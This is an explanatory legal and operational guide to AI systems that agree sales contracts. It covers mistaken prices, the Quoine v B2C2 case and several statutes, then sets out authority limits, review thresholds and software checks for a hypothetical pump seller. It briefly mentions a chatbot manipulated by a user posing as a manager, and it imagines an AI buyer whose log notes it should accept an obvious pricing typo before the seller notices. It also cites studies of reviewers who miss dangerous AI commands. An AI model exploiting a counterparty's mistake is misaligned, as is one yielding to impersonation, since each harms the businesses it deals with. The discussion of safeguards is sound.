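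The buyers' own research helped defeat their claim. Several had looked up the printer's usual price in the middle of the night to work out how much they could make by reselling it. One told a friend online that he wanted "as many as I can!" and then emailed 54 people, wondering whether the price was an error. Another buyer, a lawyer, had advised one of the others that such a contract was binding. The court did not believe that any of them thought S$66 was the real price.

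The trial judge thought a contract would be void even if the buyer merely ought to have known of the mistake. The appeal court disagreed and required actual knowledge, but a judge may infer this from the circumstances, and a buyer who deliberately ignores an obvious error counts as knowing about it. If the buyer only ought to have known, a Singapore court can still set the contract aside in equity, a more flexible body of rules, provided the buyer also behaved unconscionably. English courts probably have no such power.

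A court would readily infer that a trade buyer who accepts an offer of a $1,000 pump for $100 knows something has gone wrong, especially if the list price is on the same website. At $750, the court would have little basis for that inference, because the discount is an ordinary one. Calder's settings and internal emails could prove that it never wanted to sell at $750, but they wouldn't show what the buyer knew.

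The mistake must also concern a term of the contract, not just a reason for agreeing to it. In a 2008 English case, a company settled a claim over a delayed ship after its employee used a date for the end of unloading that was eleven days too early. The other side noticed and kept quiet, but the court still upheld the settlement. If Calder's system quotes $750 because it used last year's steel prices, even a buyer who spots the mistake may be able to hold Calder to that price.

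American law is more generous on both points. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* applies its usual test for mistake to purchases by AI systems. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially harm the mistaken party, and that party must not have borne the risk of it. The other side must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Calder could probably meet these conditions at $100. At $750 the buyer had no reason to know of the mistake, and enforcing a sale that still makes a profit would hardly be unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood also ask whether the failings of AI systems are now so well known that anyone who uses one accepts the risk. A court that thought so could hold Calder even to the $100 price, although the buyer would then profit from an error it had recognised.

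### Quoine v B2C2

Hartog and the printer buyers saw the wrong price before they accepted it. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case, software placed the orders on both sides, and no human knew about the trades until they were over.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98 per cent of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers had somebody to trade with. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges and stopped placing new orders in ether and bitcoin. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

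Two customers, Pulsar and Yu Tomita, had been trading with borrowed ether. With so few orders left, Quoine's system wrongly calculated that their collateral no longer covered their loans, and it bought ether for them at the best price so that they could repay. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders to use. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold some 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

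Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but Quoine had not given users enough notice to make the statement part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were void or voidable because Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake and B2C2 knew about it.

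The court rejected this by four votes to one. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, first found no mistake about a contract term, because both programs had traded as their programmers intended. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not fail, which was a mistake about the circumstances.

The majority then considered what B2C2 would have had to know if the mistake had been of the right kind. Both programs were deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Menon reasoned that a court should therefore trace the output back to the programmer and ask whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit that. Anything he or the people running the program learned before the contract was made also counts.

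Boonen passed this test. He had twice lowered the fallback price, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He had chosen it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he thought a trade at that price was unlikely. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority gave the email little weight because he wrote it after the contracts had formed.

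Lord Mance, who dissented, thought the email was the best evidence in the case. He agreed that the trades were not void at common law but would have let Quoine undo them in equity. He thought the majority's test required Boonen to foresee that every trade at his price would result from an error, which hardly any programmer could do. He would instead have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning the circumstances of the trades. Such a trader would have seen at once that there had been a serious malfunction, as Boonen did. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and people who use them do not agree to accept whatever happens when they break down.

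The majority answered that the parties had chosen to trade without a human check and could have bargained for a right to review the results. Mance replied that contracts could deal with most mistakes in advance, yet the law still gives relief when they don't. His approach seems better for ordinary sales, where goods stay in a warehouse until somebody sends them, but the majority's has more appeal on an exchange, where a buyer may resell within seconds. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, although B2C2 did not rely on this.

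### Why a trained model makes the test harder to apply

Calder would face the *Quoine* problem if the buyer's software accepted the $100 price. Suppose the software follows a fixed rule to accept any suitable pump below $950, and it takes Calder's offer overnight. Its programmer wanted cheap pumps and never thought about sellers' errors. Calder may be unable to escape the contract under the majority's test, even though any human buyer would have noticed the mistake. It probably can under Mance's test. At $750 Calder fails both tests, because a buyer who looked at the order in the morning would see only a good discount.

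Boonen had typed the figure of 10 bitcoin himself, so the judges could ask him why. But nobody typed a rule that made the language model accept $100. The model's developer has never heard of Calder, the vendor wrote general instructions about purchasing, and an employee of the buyer told the system to get the best price. A court could question all of them and still not learn why the system accepted.

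The trial judge in *Quoine* said the law would develop for a computer that could be said to "have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley thinks the case might have been much harder to resolve if B2C2's software had chosen its own price limits.

The model may also leave evidence that fixed code wouldn't. For example, its log might contain a note that $100 is probably a typing error and that it should accept before Calder notices. A judge might treat the note as the buyer's knowledge, even though no human at the buyer suspected an error. This would go further than the majority did in *Quoine*, but ignoring the note would let a company profit from mistakes through software in a way that it couldn't through an employee.

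The most useful part of the majority's test is probably the rule that later human knowledge counts. If the buyer's staff had noticed the system exploiting suppliers' errors and left it running, a court could find that they knew what it was doing. The rule gives companies a reason not to read their systems' logs, unless courts treat failing to look as wilful blindness.

### Article 8 of the Model Law

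Under Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, the other party may not rely on an action by a company's automated system if the company could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the company did not expect it. This rule can apply to a whole contract or just one term, such as a late-delivery penalty that the system has accepted.

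The first condition is objective. The Guide to the Model Law refers to the type of transaction, trade practice and what the company had been told about its system. An unexpected action can come from a programming error, outside interference or a system that is working as designed. At $100, the buyer might point to a warning in the vendor's manual that the system sometimes gets numbers wrong, and argue that Calder should have expected the offer. Such a general warning shouldn't be decisive, because Calder could expect occasional errors without expecting this offer. If the warning were enough, article 8 would rarely apply to the unpredictable systems UNCITRAL mainly wrote it for.

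Calder would probably meet the second condition too, because a pump buyer should realise that no supplier means to give 90 per cent off. If the buyer used software, a court could still ask what the buyer should have known, without examining a programmer's state of mind. That would bring article 8 closer to Mance's view in *Quoine* than to the majority's, although the Guide doesn't discuss the case in these terms.

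At a price of $750, Calder might meet the first condition by proving that it had set a floor of $840 and had good reason to trust the software to apply it. It would fail the second because the buyer did not know about the floor.

Article 8 is optional even for a country that enacts the rest of the Model Law. Some of those who prepared it thought existing rules on mistake were enough and that a special rule could interfere with them. Others thought a special rule would be useful in some countries. Companies can also replace Article 8 by agreement, for instance with one of the European Law Institute's definitions of an unexpected outcome. Where Article 8 applies, it leaves national rules on mistake in place, so Calder could rely on both.

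### Section 10 of the American statute

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a limited remedy for an AI system's mistake because its best-known rule mainly protects the person dealing with the system. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated program can undo the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of the error, the individual must promptly notify the other party and either return what they received or follow reasonable instructions for dealing with it. They must also not have benefited from what they received. The parties cannot contract out of this rule.

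Suppose a man buying a pump for his farm types 11 instead of 1 into Calder's chat, and the system takes the order without showing him a summary. He can cancel if he acts promptly and sends the pumps back unused. Calder can prevent this by having the system show him the order for confirmation. It is less clear whether a company can use the rule when one of its employees mistypes an order.

Calder cannot use the section to cancel either the $100 sale or the $750 sale. The official comment treats an error made by the program as a system error and leaves it to the ordinary law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood therefore read the section too broadly when they suggest that customers could use it to reverse mistaken purchases made by their own shopping assistants. A customer whose assistant orders 100 self-heating mugs instead of one hasn't made an error in dealing with somebody else's program. Their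 advice to let customers review an order before it becomes final is still good.

Another rule in section 10 may be more useful to businesses. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose Calder and a regular buyer agree that both will check each price against a shared list that caps discounts at 16 per cent, so the lowest price for a $1,000 pump is $840. If Calder runs its check but the error still gets through, and the buyer skips its own check, Calder might be able to undo the sale even at $750. But the section covers errors in transmission between the parties, so the buyer could argue that it doesn't apply to a price that was already wrong when Calder's system sent it.

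### Avoidance in German law

German law can release a mistaken party even if the other side had no reason to suspect the mistake. Under section 119 of the Civil Code, a person can avoid a declaration if they did not mean to make one with that content and would not have made it had they understood the situation. They must act without undue delay after discovering the mistake. Section 122 requires them to compensate the other party for losses from relying on the declaration, up to what that party would have gained from the contract. They owe nothing if the other party knew of the mistake or should have known.

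Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied section 119 to a sale by an online shop in 2005. An employee had entered €2,650 as the price of a laptop, but a software fault listed it on the website at €245. The court let the seller avoid the sale, treating the fault like a slip in expressing or transmitting what the seller wanted to declare.

If Calder's employee enters $1,000 and the software drops a zero, Calder is in much the same position as that shop. It can avoid the sale and will probably owe no compensation, since the buyer should have noticed.

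At $750 the result depends on how the error came about. If an employee typed 750 instead of 950, Calder can avoid the sale if it acts quickly, but it must compensate a buyer who has relied on the sale. If the buyer let a rival's offer of $900 expire and now must pay $950 per pump, it loses $1,000 on twenty pumps. That is within the limit of $4,000, the amount the buyer would have saved under the contract with Calder compared with buying at $950.

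If the AI system itself decided during a negotiation that $750 was a sensible price, Calder's case for avoidance is much weaker. German courts generally refuse avoidance when someone says what they meant to say but miscalculated beforehand. A court could see the system's poor judgement as that kind of error and hold Calder to the sale. It could also reason that Calder never wanted to offer less than $840, so the declaration did not match Calder's intention. The first view seems more likely if Calder gave the system discretion over prices. At $100 the distinction matters less, because a buyer who insists on an obviously wrong price may be acting in bad faith.

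### Honouring the price or withdrawing it

Even when Calder has a legal way out, it has to decide whether to use it. Honouring the $100 price would lose Calder $12,000, so that commitment may be worth disputing. Honouring the $750 price would still make a $1,000 profit. Suppose Calder refuses to deliver at $750, the buyer pays a rival $950 per pump, and Calder resells its twenty pumps at list price. Calder earns $5,000 more from the resale than it would have from the buyer but owes the buyer $4,000 in damages. It comes out $1,000 ahead before legal costs and has probably lost a customer. BMW Toronto chose to honour its chatbot's offer, though it could have disputed it.

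The calculation changes when the same error reaches many buyers. The printer seller could not sensibly have supplied 4,086 printers at S$66. It removed the product as soon as a customer's question revealed the error, and emailed all the buyers the next day to refuse their orders.

Calder should also act that quickly. If it ships the pumps after learning of the error, it may be approving the sale. Delay also gives the buyer time to resell them. At common law, a contract that is void for mistake gives the buyer no title to pass on, so even an innocent customer who later buys the pumps may have no right to them. If the contract is only voidable, as in equity, a court will protect someone who bought the pumps in good faith before Calder acted.

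Calder should first stop dispatch and switch off automatic confirmations. A person should then write to each buyer, identifying the order, giving the intended price and offering a refund. Leaving this to the system that made the error is risky, because one apologetic message telling the buyer not to worry about the order could undo the person's notice.

### Claims against the software vendor

When Calder has to honour a sale, it will want the vendor to pay. Such a claim usually depends on the vendor's contract, and Calder has to prove that the vendor broke a promise in it. Vendors commonly promise that the service will be available and will work broadly as documented, but not that every answer will be right. If Calder's own employee typed the wrong floor, Calder probably has no claim.

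Software contracts also commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous twelve months and exclude lost profits. If Calder pays $500 a month, it can recover at most $6,000 of its $12,000 loss on the $100 pumps. If twenty buyers place the same order before anyone notices, Calder loses $240,000 and the cap is still $6,000. At a price of $750, Calder may have no claim, because its loss is lost profit.

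The vendor may have little protection itself. Stern and Greenwood found that many language-model providers put heavy liability on the companies that build products on their models, sometimes with no cap on certain claims. A vendor in that position has good reason to pass the risk on to Calder. Instead of a guarantee of accuracy, Calder could more realistically ask for a promise that the system will never send a price below Calder's floor, with a higher liability cap if it does. The vendor can keep that promise by checking prices with ordinary code.

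Honouring a mistaken price without being legally bound to can weaken the claim against the vendor. If Calder could have escaped the $100 sale but delivered the pumps to please a customer, the vendor will argue that Calder chose to lose the money. Calder should give the vendor notice and take legal advice before it pays or delivers anything.

### What insurance covers

Ordinary business insurance usually doesn't cover losses from a mistaken price. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation. They could pay for damage to the warehouse in the earlier example, which flooded after a wrong answer about seawater, but would not normally pay the $12,000 that Calder loses by selling pumps below cost.

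Even the cover for flooding is now less certain. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that adds the broadest exclusion can refuse a claim for injury or damage arising from a chatbot's answer. Professional liability policies cover some financial losses that a company's mistakes cause others, but often exclude the cost of performing the company's own contracts. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has also drafted a much wider AI exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies.

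Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims against companies whose AI systems perform worse than expected. The insurer measures the system's performance beforehand and pays only if it later falls below that level, for example if a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time is now right only 85 per cent of the time. A single mistaken offer of pumps at $100 might not be covered if the system is otherwise as accurate as before.

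Before relying on any policy, Calder should ask the insurer in writing whether it would pay for a sale at a price the system was not allowed to offer. It should also check the excess, the part of each loss it must pay itself, since an excess of $25,000 would leave it with the whole $12,000 loss. Many liability policies also require the insurer's consent before the company admits liability or settles, so Calder could lose its cover if it promises to honour the price before the insurer agrees.

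## Setting limits by entity, value, term and exception

Calder can seldom count on its insurer or its software vendor to pay for a bad sale, so it has good reason to restrict what its AI system can agree to. Companies already restrict employees through a schedule of delegated authority, a table of who may approve which commitments. Massey Services, an American pest-control company, limits new contracts by total value and length in its *Limits of Authority* (2014). Its chief financial officer may approve "$100,000 and/or three years", a vice-president "$10,000 and/or one year" and a corporate director "$2,500 and/or six months".

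Sales staff often have less power than that. Under GitLab's *Sales Guide*, nobody in the software company's sales organisation may sign agreements. At Sourcegraph, another software company, the *Contract Review and Signature Authority Policy* (2023) lets salespeople send a standard order on the company's online terms without further approval, but they must take any other order to a "deal desk", and the financial controller normally signs. A company that lets an AI system accept orders may therefore be giving it a power that its own salespeople lack.

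### Turning the schedule into a test

A program needs a rule that gives one answer for every deal, whereas an employee can ask what an unclear schedule means. Under Massey Services' limits, it is unclear whether a contract must meet both the value and term limits or only one. A vice-president could approve an $8,000 contract lasting two years if one is enough, but not if both are required. Renewals on "substantially the same terms" need only the department vice-president's approval, but someone must still judge whether the terms are similar enough.

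Loyalist College's *Contract Review and Signing Authority* is easier to program because every lease is clearly either within its limits or over them. A senior vice-president may approve a lease of up to 10 years and up to $1,500,000 in total value. Longer or more valuable leases also need approval from the president and the board of governors.

Calder could write its rule the same way:

*The system may commit Calder only if the entity, exposure, price floor, term and exception checks all pass. If any check fails, or the system lacks the information to run it, the deal goes to a named person.*

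All the checks must pass because a good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another. For Calder, an excellent price does not offset a promise of unlimited compensation. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, similarly proves that software for reading invoices and bank statements can have a better average score while being worse at the most important task, such as getting the amounts right.

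Missing information counts as a failure because a vague request would otherwise get through more easily than a precise one. The UK government's guidance *Valuation of Contracts* similarly requires public bodies to treat a contract as above the threshold if they can't estimate its value. Referrals must also go to a named person, because a referral to "the team", like the one BMW Toronto's chatbot offered Giacomelli, may reach nobody.

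Law firms give similar advice in general terms. Baker McKenzie advises companies to build documented authority limits and human approval points into AI systems from the start, and Härting suggests technical limits on price or quantity. Some companies have already put the limits on their staff's authority into software. According to Mattermost's *Contracts*, the company has coded its approvals matrix and signing policy into its contract-management program.

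### Entity

The entity check covers both sides of the deal. For Calder, it sets which group company the system may bind. Idaho State University's *Contract Approval and Execution* (2009) requires the university's correct name on every contract, and Calder's system should likewise name Calder Canada as the seller in every quotation. If a customer wants a single contract for pumps and repairs, Calder Service would also have to be a party, so the system should refer the request even if the price is acceptable.

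On the buyer's side, Calder needs a list of approved customers. The system should identify a customer from the account they have logged into and ignore what they type about themselves, since one user of the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot got a lower price by posing as a manager. A person should handle new customers and those who have reached their credit limit. Foreign buyers may need a separate check, as at Idaho State, where any contract with a foreign entity must go to the export control office. The list should also record which customers belong to the same corporate group, so that Calder can count their orders together.

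### Value and the price floor

The value limit should apply to exposure, which is the most that Calder could owe or lose over the whole length of a commitment, including through duties that arise only if something goes wrong. Suppose a buyer asks for 40 pumps a month at $1,000 each for 24 months. A $50,000 limit on invoices would allow the deal because the first invoice would be for $40,000, even though Calder would be agreeing to supply 960 pumps for $960,000.

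Idaho State University includes the initial period and any options to renew or buy more in a contract's value. The UK guidance also uses the maximum payable, including options. If the pump buyer may extend the deal for another 24 months at the same price, the value doubles to $1,920,000, even if the extension seems unlikely. Counting the option is sensible because the buyer will tend to use it when pump prices have risen, which is when Calder would least want to sell at the old price.

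Both rules are mainly for organisations that pay the contract price, whereas Calder receives it. But Calder might have to refund the whole price if the pumps don't work, so the price is a reasonable starting figure. Calder then has to add anything else it could owe, such as $96,000 for a late-delivery penalty of 10 per cent on the $960,000 contract. The total isn't a maximum, because Calder could also be liable for damage caused by a faulty pump, such as a flooded warehouse. Calder would need standard terms that limit its liability for such damage as far as the law allows. The exposure figure is reliable only while the system can't change those terms.

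An exposure limit can catch a mistake in quantity that a price limit would miss. Härting gives the example of an AI system that orders 1,000 units instead of 100, perhaps at the right price per unit. But an exposure limit is a poor check on underpricing, because exposure shrinks as the price falls. Twenty pumps at $90 instead of $900 come to $1,800, well within any sensible value limit. Calder therefore needs its $840 price floor as well.

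The floor should apply to what Calder actually receives for each pump. *Rules that trigger a deal desk review in dealhub*, from the software company Gem, treats a free period as a 100 per cent discount on that line of the order and counts it towards the overall discount. By the same logic, a buyer who orders 20 pumps at $900 and gets two more free pays $18,000 for 22 pumps, or about $818 each. That is below the floor, even though the system never quoted a price under $900. Free delivery and longer payment periods also reduce what a sale is worth, and Gem requires a manager's approval to give small customers more than 30 days to pay.

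### Term

A long contract can be risky even if its exposure is small. An order for one pump every two months for five years at $900 comes to only $27,000. But the $840 floor is based on what a pump costs to make today, and Calder doesn't know what one will cost in year four. If the cost has risen from $700 to $950 by then, Calder loses $50 on every pump it still has to deliver.

Automatic renewal makes a contract's length harder to measure. If only the buyer can stop the renewal, Calder should treat the contract as having no end, so it fails the length check. If Calder can stop the renewal, someone has to remember the date, so it is simpler to bar the system from agreeing to any automatic renewal.

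The term limit should also cover how long an offer stays open. If Calder can't withdraw an offer for 30 days, the buyer can wait, then accept if prices elsewhere rise or buy from a rival if they fall. A hundred open offers of $20,000 each could also become $2 million of orders in one afternoon, so Calder should count each open offer as though the buyer had already accepted it.

The system's authority needs a term too. In FDU's *Delegation of Authority Letter* (2020), a one-page form from an American university, an official fills in a maximum amount, the types of contract and a starting date. The authority lasts until the official changes or revokes it, and the recipient can't pass it on. At Idaho State, authority belongs to a particular employee in a particular post, and a successor must apply for a new delegation. Calder could treat a new model like a new employee, so that when the vendor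 replaces the model, the old authority would lapse until Calder has tested the replacement. A ban on further delegation would also stop the system from handing a negotiation to another AI system that Calder has never examined.

### Exceptions

Some terms should always go to a person because the losses they can cause have little to do with the price. An indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses, can turn the sale of one $1,000 pump into an open-ended liability. Idaho State requires its staff to delete any such promise and to consult the university's lawyers if the other side insists. If Calder grants one dealer exclusivity in Ontario, it may lose every other customer in the province without owing that dealer anything. Sales of regulated goods should also go to a person because they can break the law at any price. Some corrosion-resistant pumps, for example, need an export licence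 because they can be used to make chemical weapons.

A program can't reliably find such terms by searching for words like "indemnify". A buyer might write, "You'll sort it out if any of our customers complain about the pumps," and a court could read that as an indemnity. It is safer to define what the system may agree to and treat everything else as an exception. Idaho State exempts contracts on its approved templates from legal review if staff have only filled in the blanks, such as the parties and the amount, though a few kinds of contract always need review. A program can check whether only the blanks were filled in by comparing the final document with the template.

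The buyer's own form therefore counts as an exception even if it looks harmless. Sourcegraph has a stricter policy and doesn't accept customers' forms for its main service agreement unless the two sides' lawyers talk. Calder will refer some ordinary purchase orders as a result, but it can reduce these referrals by agreeing a framework contract with each regular customer. The system then handles only quantities, prices and delivery dates.

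### Limits across many deals

Each of these checks covers only one deal. Suppose Calder limits exposure to $50,000 per order, and the system quotes $860 per pump on orders of fifty when it should quote $960. Each order is worth $43,000 and the price is above the floor, so every check passes, but each quotation is $5,000 too low. C.H. Robinson's AI system answers 600 requests for quotes in about nine hours. If Calder's system sent that many of these quotations and every buyer accepted, Calder would lose $3 million.

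A cumulative cap limits the total the system may commit in a period. With a daily cap of $400,000, Calder's system would stop after nine such orders, having lost $45,000. A person must review the orders before restarting the system, because a cap that resets at midnight would allow another $45,000 loss the next day.

A daily cap on value does not stop an error that loses money slowly. At five orders a day, the system would stay below $400,000 and lose the $3 million over 120 working days. Calder could also cap the total discount from its $1,000 list price, say at $100,000 a month. At the right price of $960, an order of fifty pumps uses $2,000 of the cap, so the system could take fifty such orders a month. At the mistaken price of $860, each order uses $7,000, so the system would stop after fourteen orders and a loss of $70,000.

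Rate limits restrict how many commitments the system can make in an hour. They help most when prices are far too low, because underpriced orders arrive quickly but use up little of a value cap. The Singapore printer seller had hundreds of orders before it noticed its mistake. A limit of twenty orders an hour, with an alert to the sales manager when the system reaches it, would give Calder a chance to investigate a surge in pump orders.

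Buyers can also get around a limit by splitting an order. A customer who wants sixty pumps at $900 would exceed Calder's $50,000 limit by $4,000, but two orders of thirty would each pass. UK public bodies could split their purchases in the same way, so they must add together those they could reasonably combine, unless they have a good reason not to. *Valuation of Contracts* accepts that a business unit with its own budget may have such a reason. A program can't judge reasons, but it can add up everything a customer's group has ordered in the past 30 days and refer the next order if the total is too high. The total has to cover all conversations and sales channels, or the buyer can place one order in the chat and the other by email.

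### When a human check pays for itself

If a person reviewed every order, Calder would lose most of the speed it wanted from the system. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on the chance that an order contains an error (*p*), the loss if the error goes through (*L*), the chance that the reviewer catches it (*d*) and the cost of the review (*c*).

Without a review, the expected loss on an order is *pL*. With a review, Calder pays *c* and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is *c* + (1 − *d*)*pL*. The review is cheaper when

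*dpL* > *c*.

Suppose one order in 200 contains an error, the reviewer catches four errors out of five, and a review costs $40 in staff time. Calder should then refer an order for review if an error in it could cost more than $40 ÷ (0.8 × 0.005), or $10,000.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. Lonkar's version allows for errors that the reviewer misses, and it reduces to the formula above if the share missed is fixed.

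The referral threshold is an amount of possible loss, so Calder has to convert it into an order size. If an order passes the price floor, Calder can lose at most $160 per pump to a pricing error, compared with the list price. The $50,000 exposure limit allows a buyer to order at most 59 pumps at $840 each, so the largest pricing loss is $9,440, which is within the $10,000 threshold. If the system made errors in 2 per cent of orders, the threshold would fall to $2,500 and the exposure limit to about $13,000.

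Calder can't know the error rate without testing. By Lonkar's formula, it would need 598 consecutive error-free test orders to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 0.5 per cent. This assumes the test orders are independent and resemble real ones. The second assumption fails because buyers are more likely to accept a price that is too low than one that is too high, so errors that hurt Calder will be more common in accepted orders than in its quotations.

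The formula also treats errors as separate events. If an employee enters the wrong cost, every order that day may be wrong, so Calder needs the cumulative caps even if its average error rate is low. An average is also a poor guide to losses that could ruin the company. A one-in-200 chance of losing $1 million has an expected cost of only $5,000, but Calder may not survive the loss.

Some designs rely partly on the model to decide when to refer an action. Under a rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a system refers an action if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds its spending limit. Calder can check the last two conditions from outside the model, but the first may depend on the model's own estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to predict human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan, and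 then to act on the prediction or refer it. GPT-5-mini tended to act once its information was about 53 per cent accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to act only once the figure reached 91 per cent. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76 to 97 per cent, while their actual average accuracy ranged from 75 to 80 per cent.

Telling one model, Qwen3.5-9B, that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a referral barely improved its choices. Letting it reason at length as well raised its share of correct choices from 62 to 79 per cent, and further training made it almost perfect, as long as it received an accurate figure for how reliable its prediction was. Stronger models have appeared since, but a company would still have to test each one. It is simpler for Calder to set the threshold itself and use the model's uncertainty only as an extra reason to refer a deal.

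### Reviewers who miss errors

The assumption that a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors is probably the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused commands proposed by an AI coding tool. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

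With a detection rate of 13.6 per cent, Calder's threshold rises from $10,000 to about $59,000, and at 5 per cent it reaches $160,000. A sales manager who checks prices should do better than this. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic used the results to argue for its automatic checker. But reviewers on real projects seem to grow less careful over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments on individual lines. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written code fell.

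Taken literally, the formula means Calder should refer fewer orders the worse its reviewers are. That saves staff time but lets larger mistakes through, so Calder should first try to improve the reviews. Reviewers may also do better if they are sent fewer routine orders. Anthropic found that users of a tool rejected 3 per cent of its requests to run a command but 39 per cent of the plans it proposed. People may look more carefully at a substantial question that comes up less often, though they may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another.

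A clearer screen may not be enough to make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI system's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and planting known errors to see whether they still notice. Calder could plant twenty wrong prices a month among the referred orders. If the sales manager catches sixteen, the assumed catch rate of 80 per cent is about right. Calder would have to remove the planted orders before they reached a customer.

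Reviewers also tend to catch more errors when they have more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model that reviewed financial briefs written by AI, some of which contained planted errors. The model caught 32 per cent of the faulty briefs when it could look up one figure, 48 per cent with three lookups and all of them with nine. This isn't direct evidence about human reviewers, but it suggests that Calder could use a partial review as well as a full one or none. Suppose a full review costs $40 and catches every error, while a quick look costs a ninth as much and catches 32 per cent. If 0.5 per cent of orders contain errors, the quick look pays for itself once the possible loss exceeds about $2,800, and the full review is better above about $10,500.

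The $40 may also be too low. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of delay, because other work waits while a busy reviewer checks a draft. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also includes false alarms, where a reviewer rejects good work. If Calder's reviewer wrongly rejects one good order in a hundred, and each would have earned $4,000, the cost of a review rises to about $80 and the threshold doubles to about $20,000.

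### Calder's authority table

Calder's table below names three invented managers: Maria Lund in sales, Peter Hale in finance and Ruth Adler, the company's lawyer. Each would need a deputy for holidays. If a deal fails several checks, everyone named beside those checks must approve it. Customers can't see the table and could hold Calder to a deal that breaks its limits, so the software has to apply them before a message goes out.

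| Limit | The system may commit alone if | Otherwise ask |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Calder Canada is the seller, and the buyer is logged into an approved account within its credit limit | Lund |
| Exposure | The total is at most $50,000, including options, penalties and everything the buyer's group has ordered or been offered in the past 30 days | Hale |
| Price floor | Calder receives at least $840 per pump after free goods, delivery and other concessions | Lund |
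| Term | Delivery ends within 90 days, the contract doesn't renew, and the offer expires the same day | Lund |
| Exceptions | The contract is Calder's template with only the blanks filled in, and the goods need no export licence | Adler |
| All deals together | The system has committed no more than $400,000 that day, $100,000 in discounts that month and twenty orders that hour | Hale |
| The authority itself | Calder has tested the current model and renewed the authority within the past six months | Hale |

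Five requests arrive on the same day, all from approved customers:

| Request | Failed checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty pumps at $900 on the standard template, delivered in two weeks | None, with an exposure of $18,000 | The system accepts |
| Forty pumps a month at $1,000 for 24 months | Exposure ($960,000) and term | Hale and Lund decide |
| Twenty pumps at $900 with two more free | Price floor (about $818 per pump) | Lund decides |
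| One pump at $1,000, with an added sentence making Calder pay any claims from the buyer's customers | Exception, and exposure because nobody can calculate it | Adler and Hale decide |
| Thirty pumps at $900 from a company whose sister company ordered thirty that morning | Exposure ($54,000 together) | Hale decides |

The request for a single pump is the smallest of the five, but it could cost Calder the most. It would have passed a limit based on invoices immediately. The sister company's order may be innocent, and Hale can approve it within minutes if he learns that the two companies run separate warehouses with their own budgets.

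The 24-month request may also be good business, since every pump would sell at list price. While Hale and Lund consider it, the system could offer the first forty pumps as a separate order for $40,000, which is within its authority. The system must make clear that Calder has not agreed to the other 920, because a friendly message about looking forward to the next two years could suggest otherwise.

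## Enforcing the limits in software

To enforce the authority table, Calder can divide the work between the AI model, which reads requests and writes to customers, and ordinary code, which sets the price, applies the limits and issues the quotation. This is safer than pasting the table into the AI system's instructions and telling it to obey, though that would be the quickest approach.

### One quotation from request to issue

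Suppose Brant Farms, a regular customer logged into its account, asks in Calder's chat for twenty pumps within two weeks, with a discount and free delivery. The model turns the request into a draft with fixed fields for the account, product, quantity, delivery date and requested concessions, and leaves the price blank.

A pricing engine, which calculates prices from stored costs and discount rules, fills in $900 per pump. Delivery will cost Calder $1,000, or $50 per pump, so Calder will keep $850 per pump after delivery.

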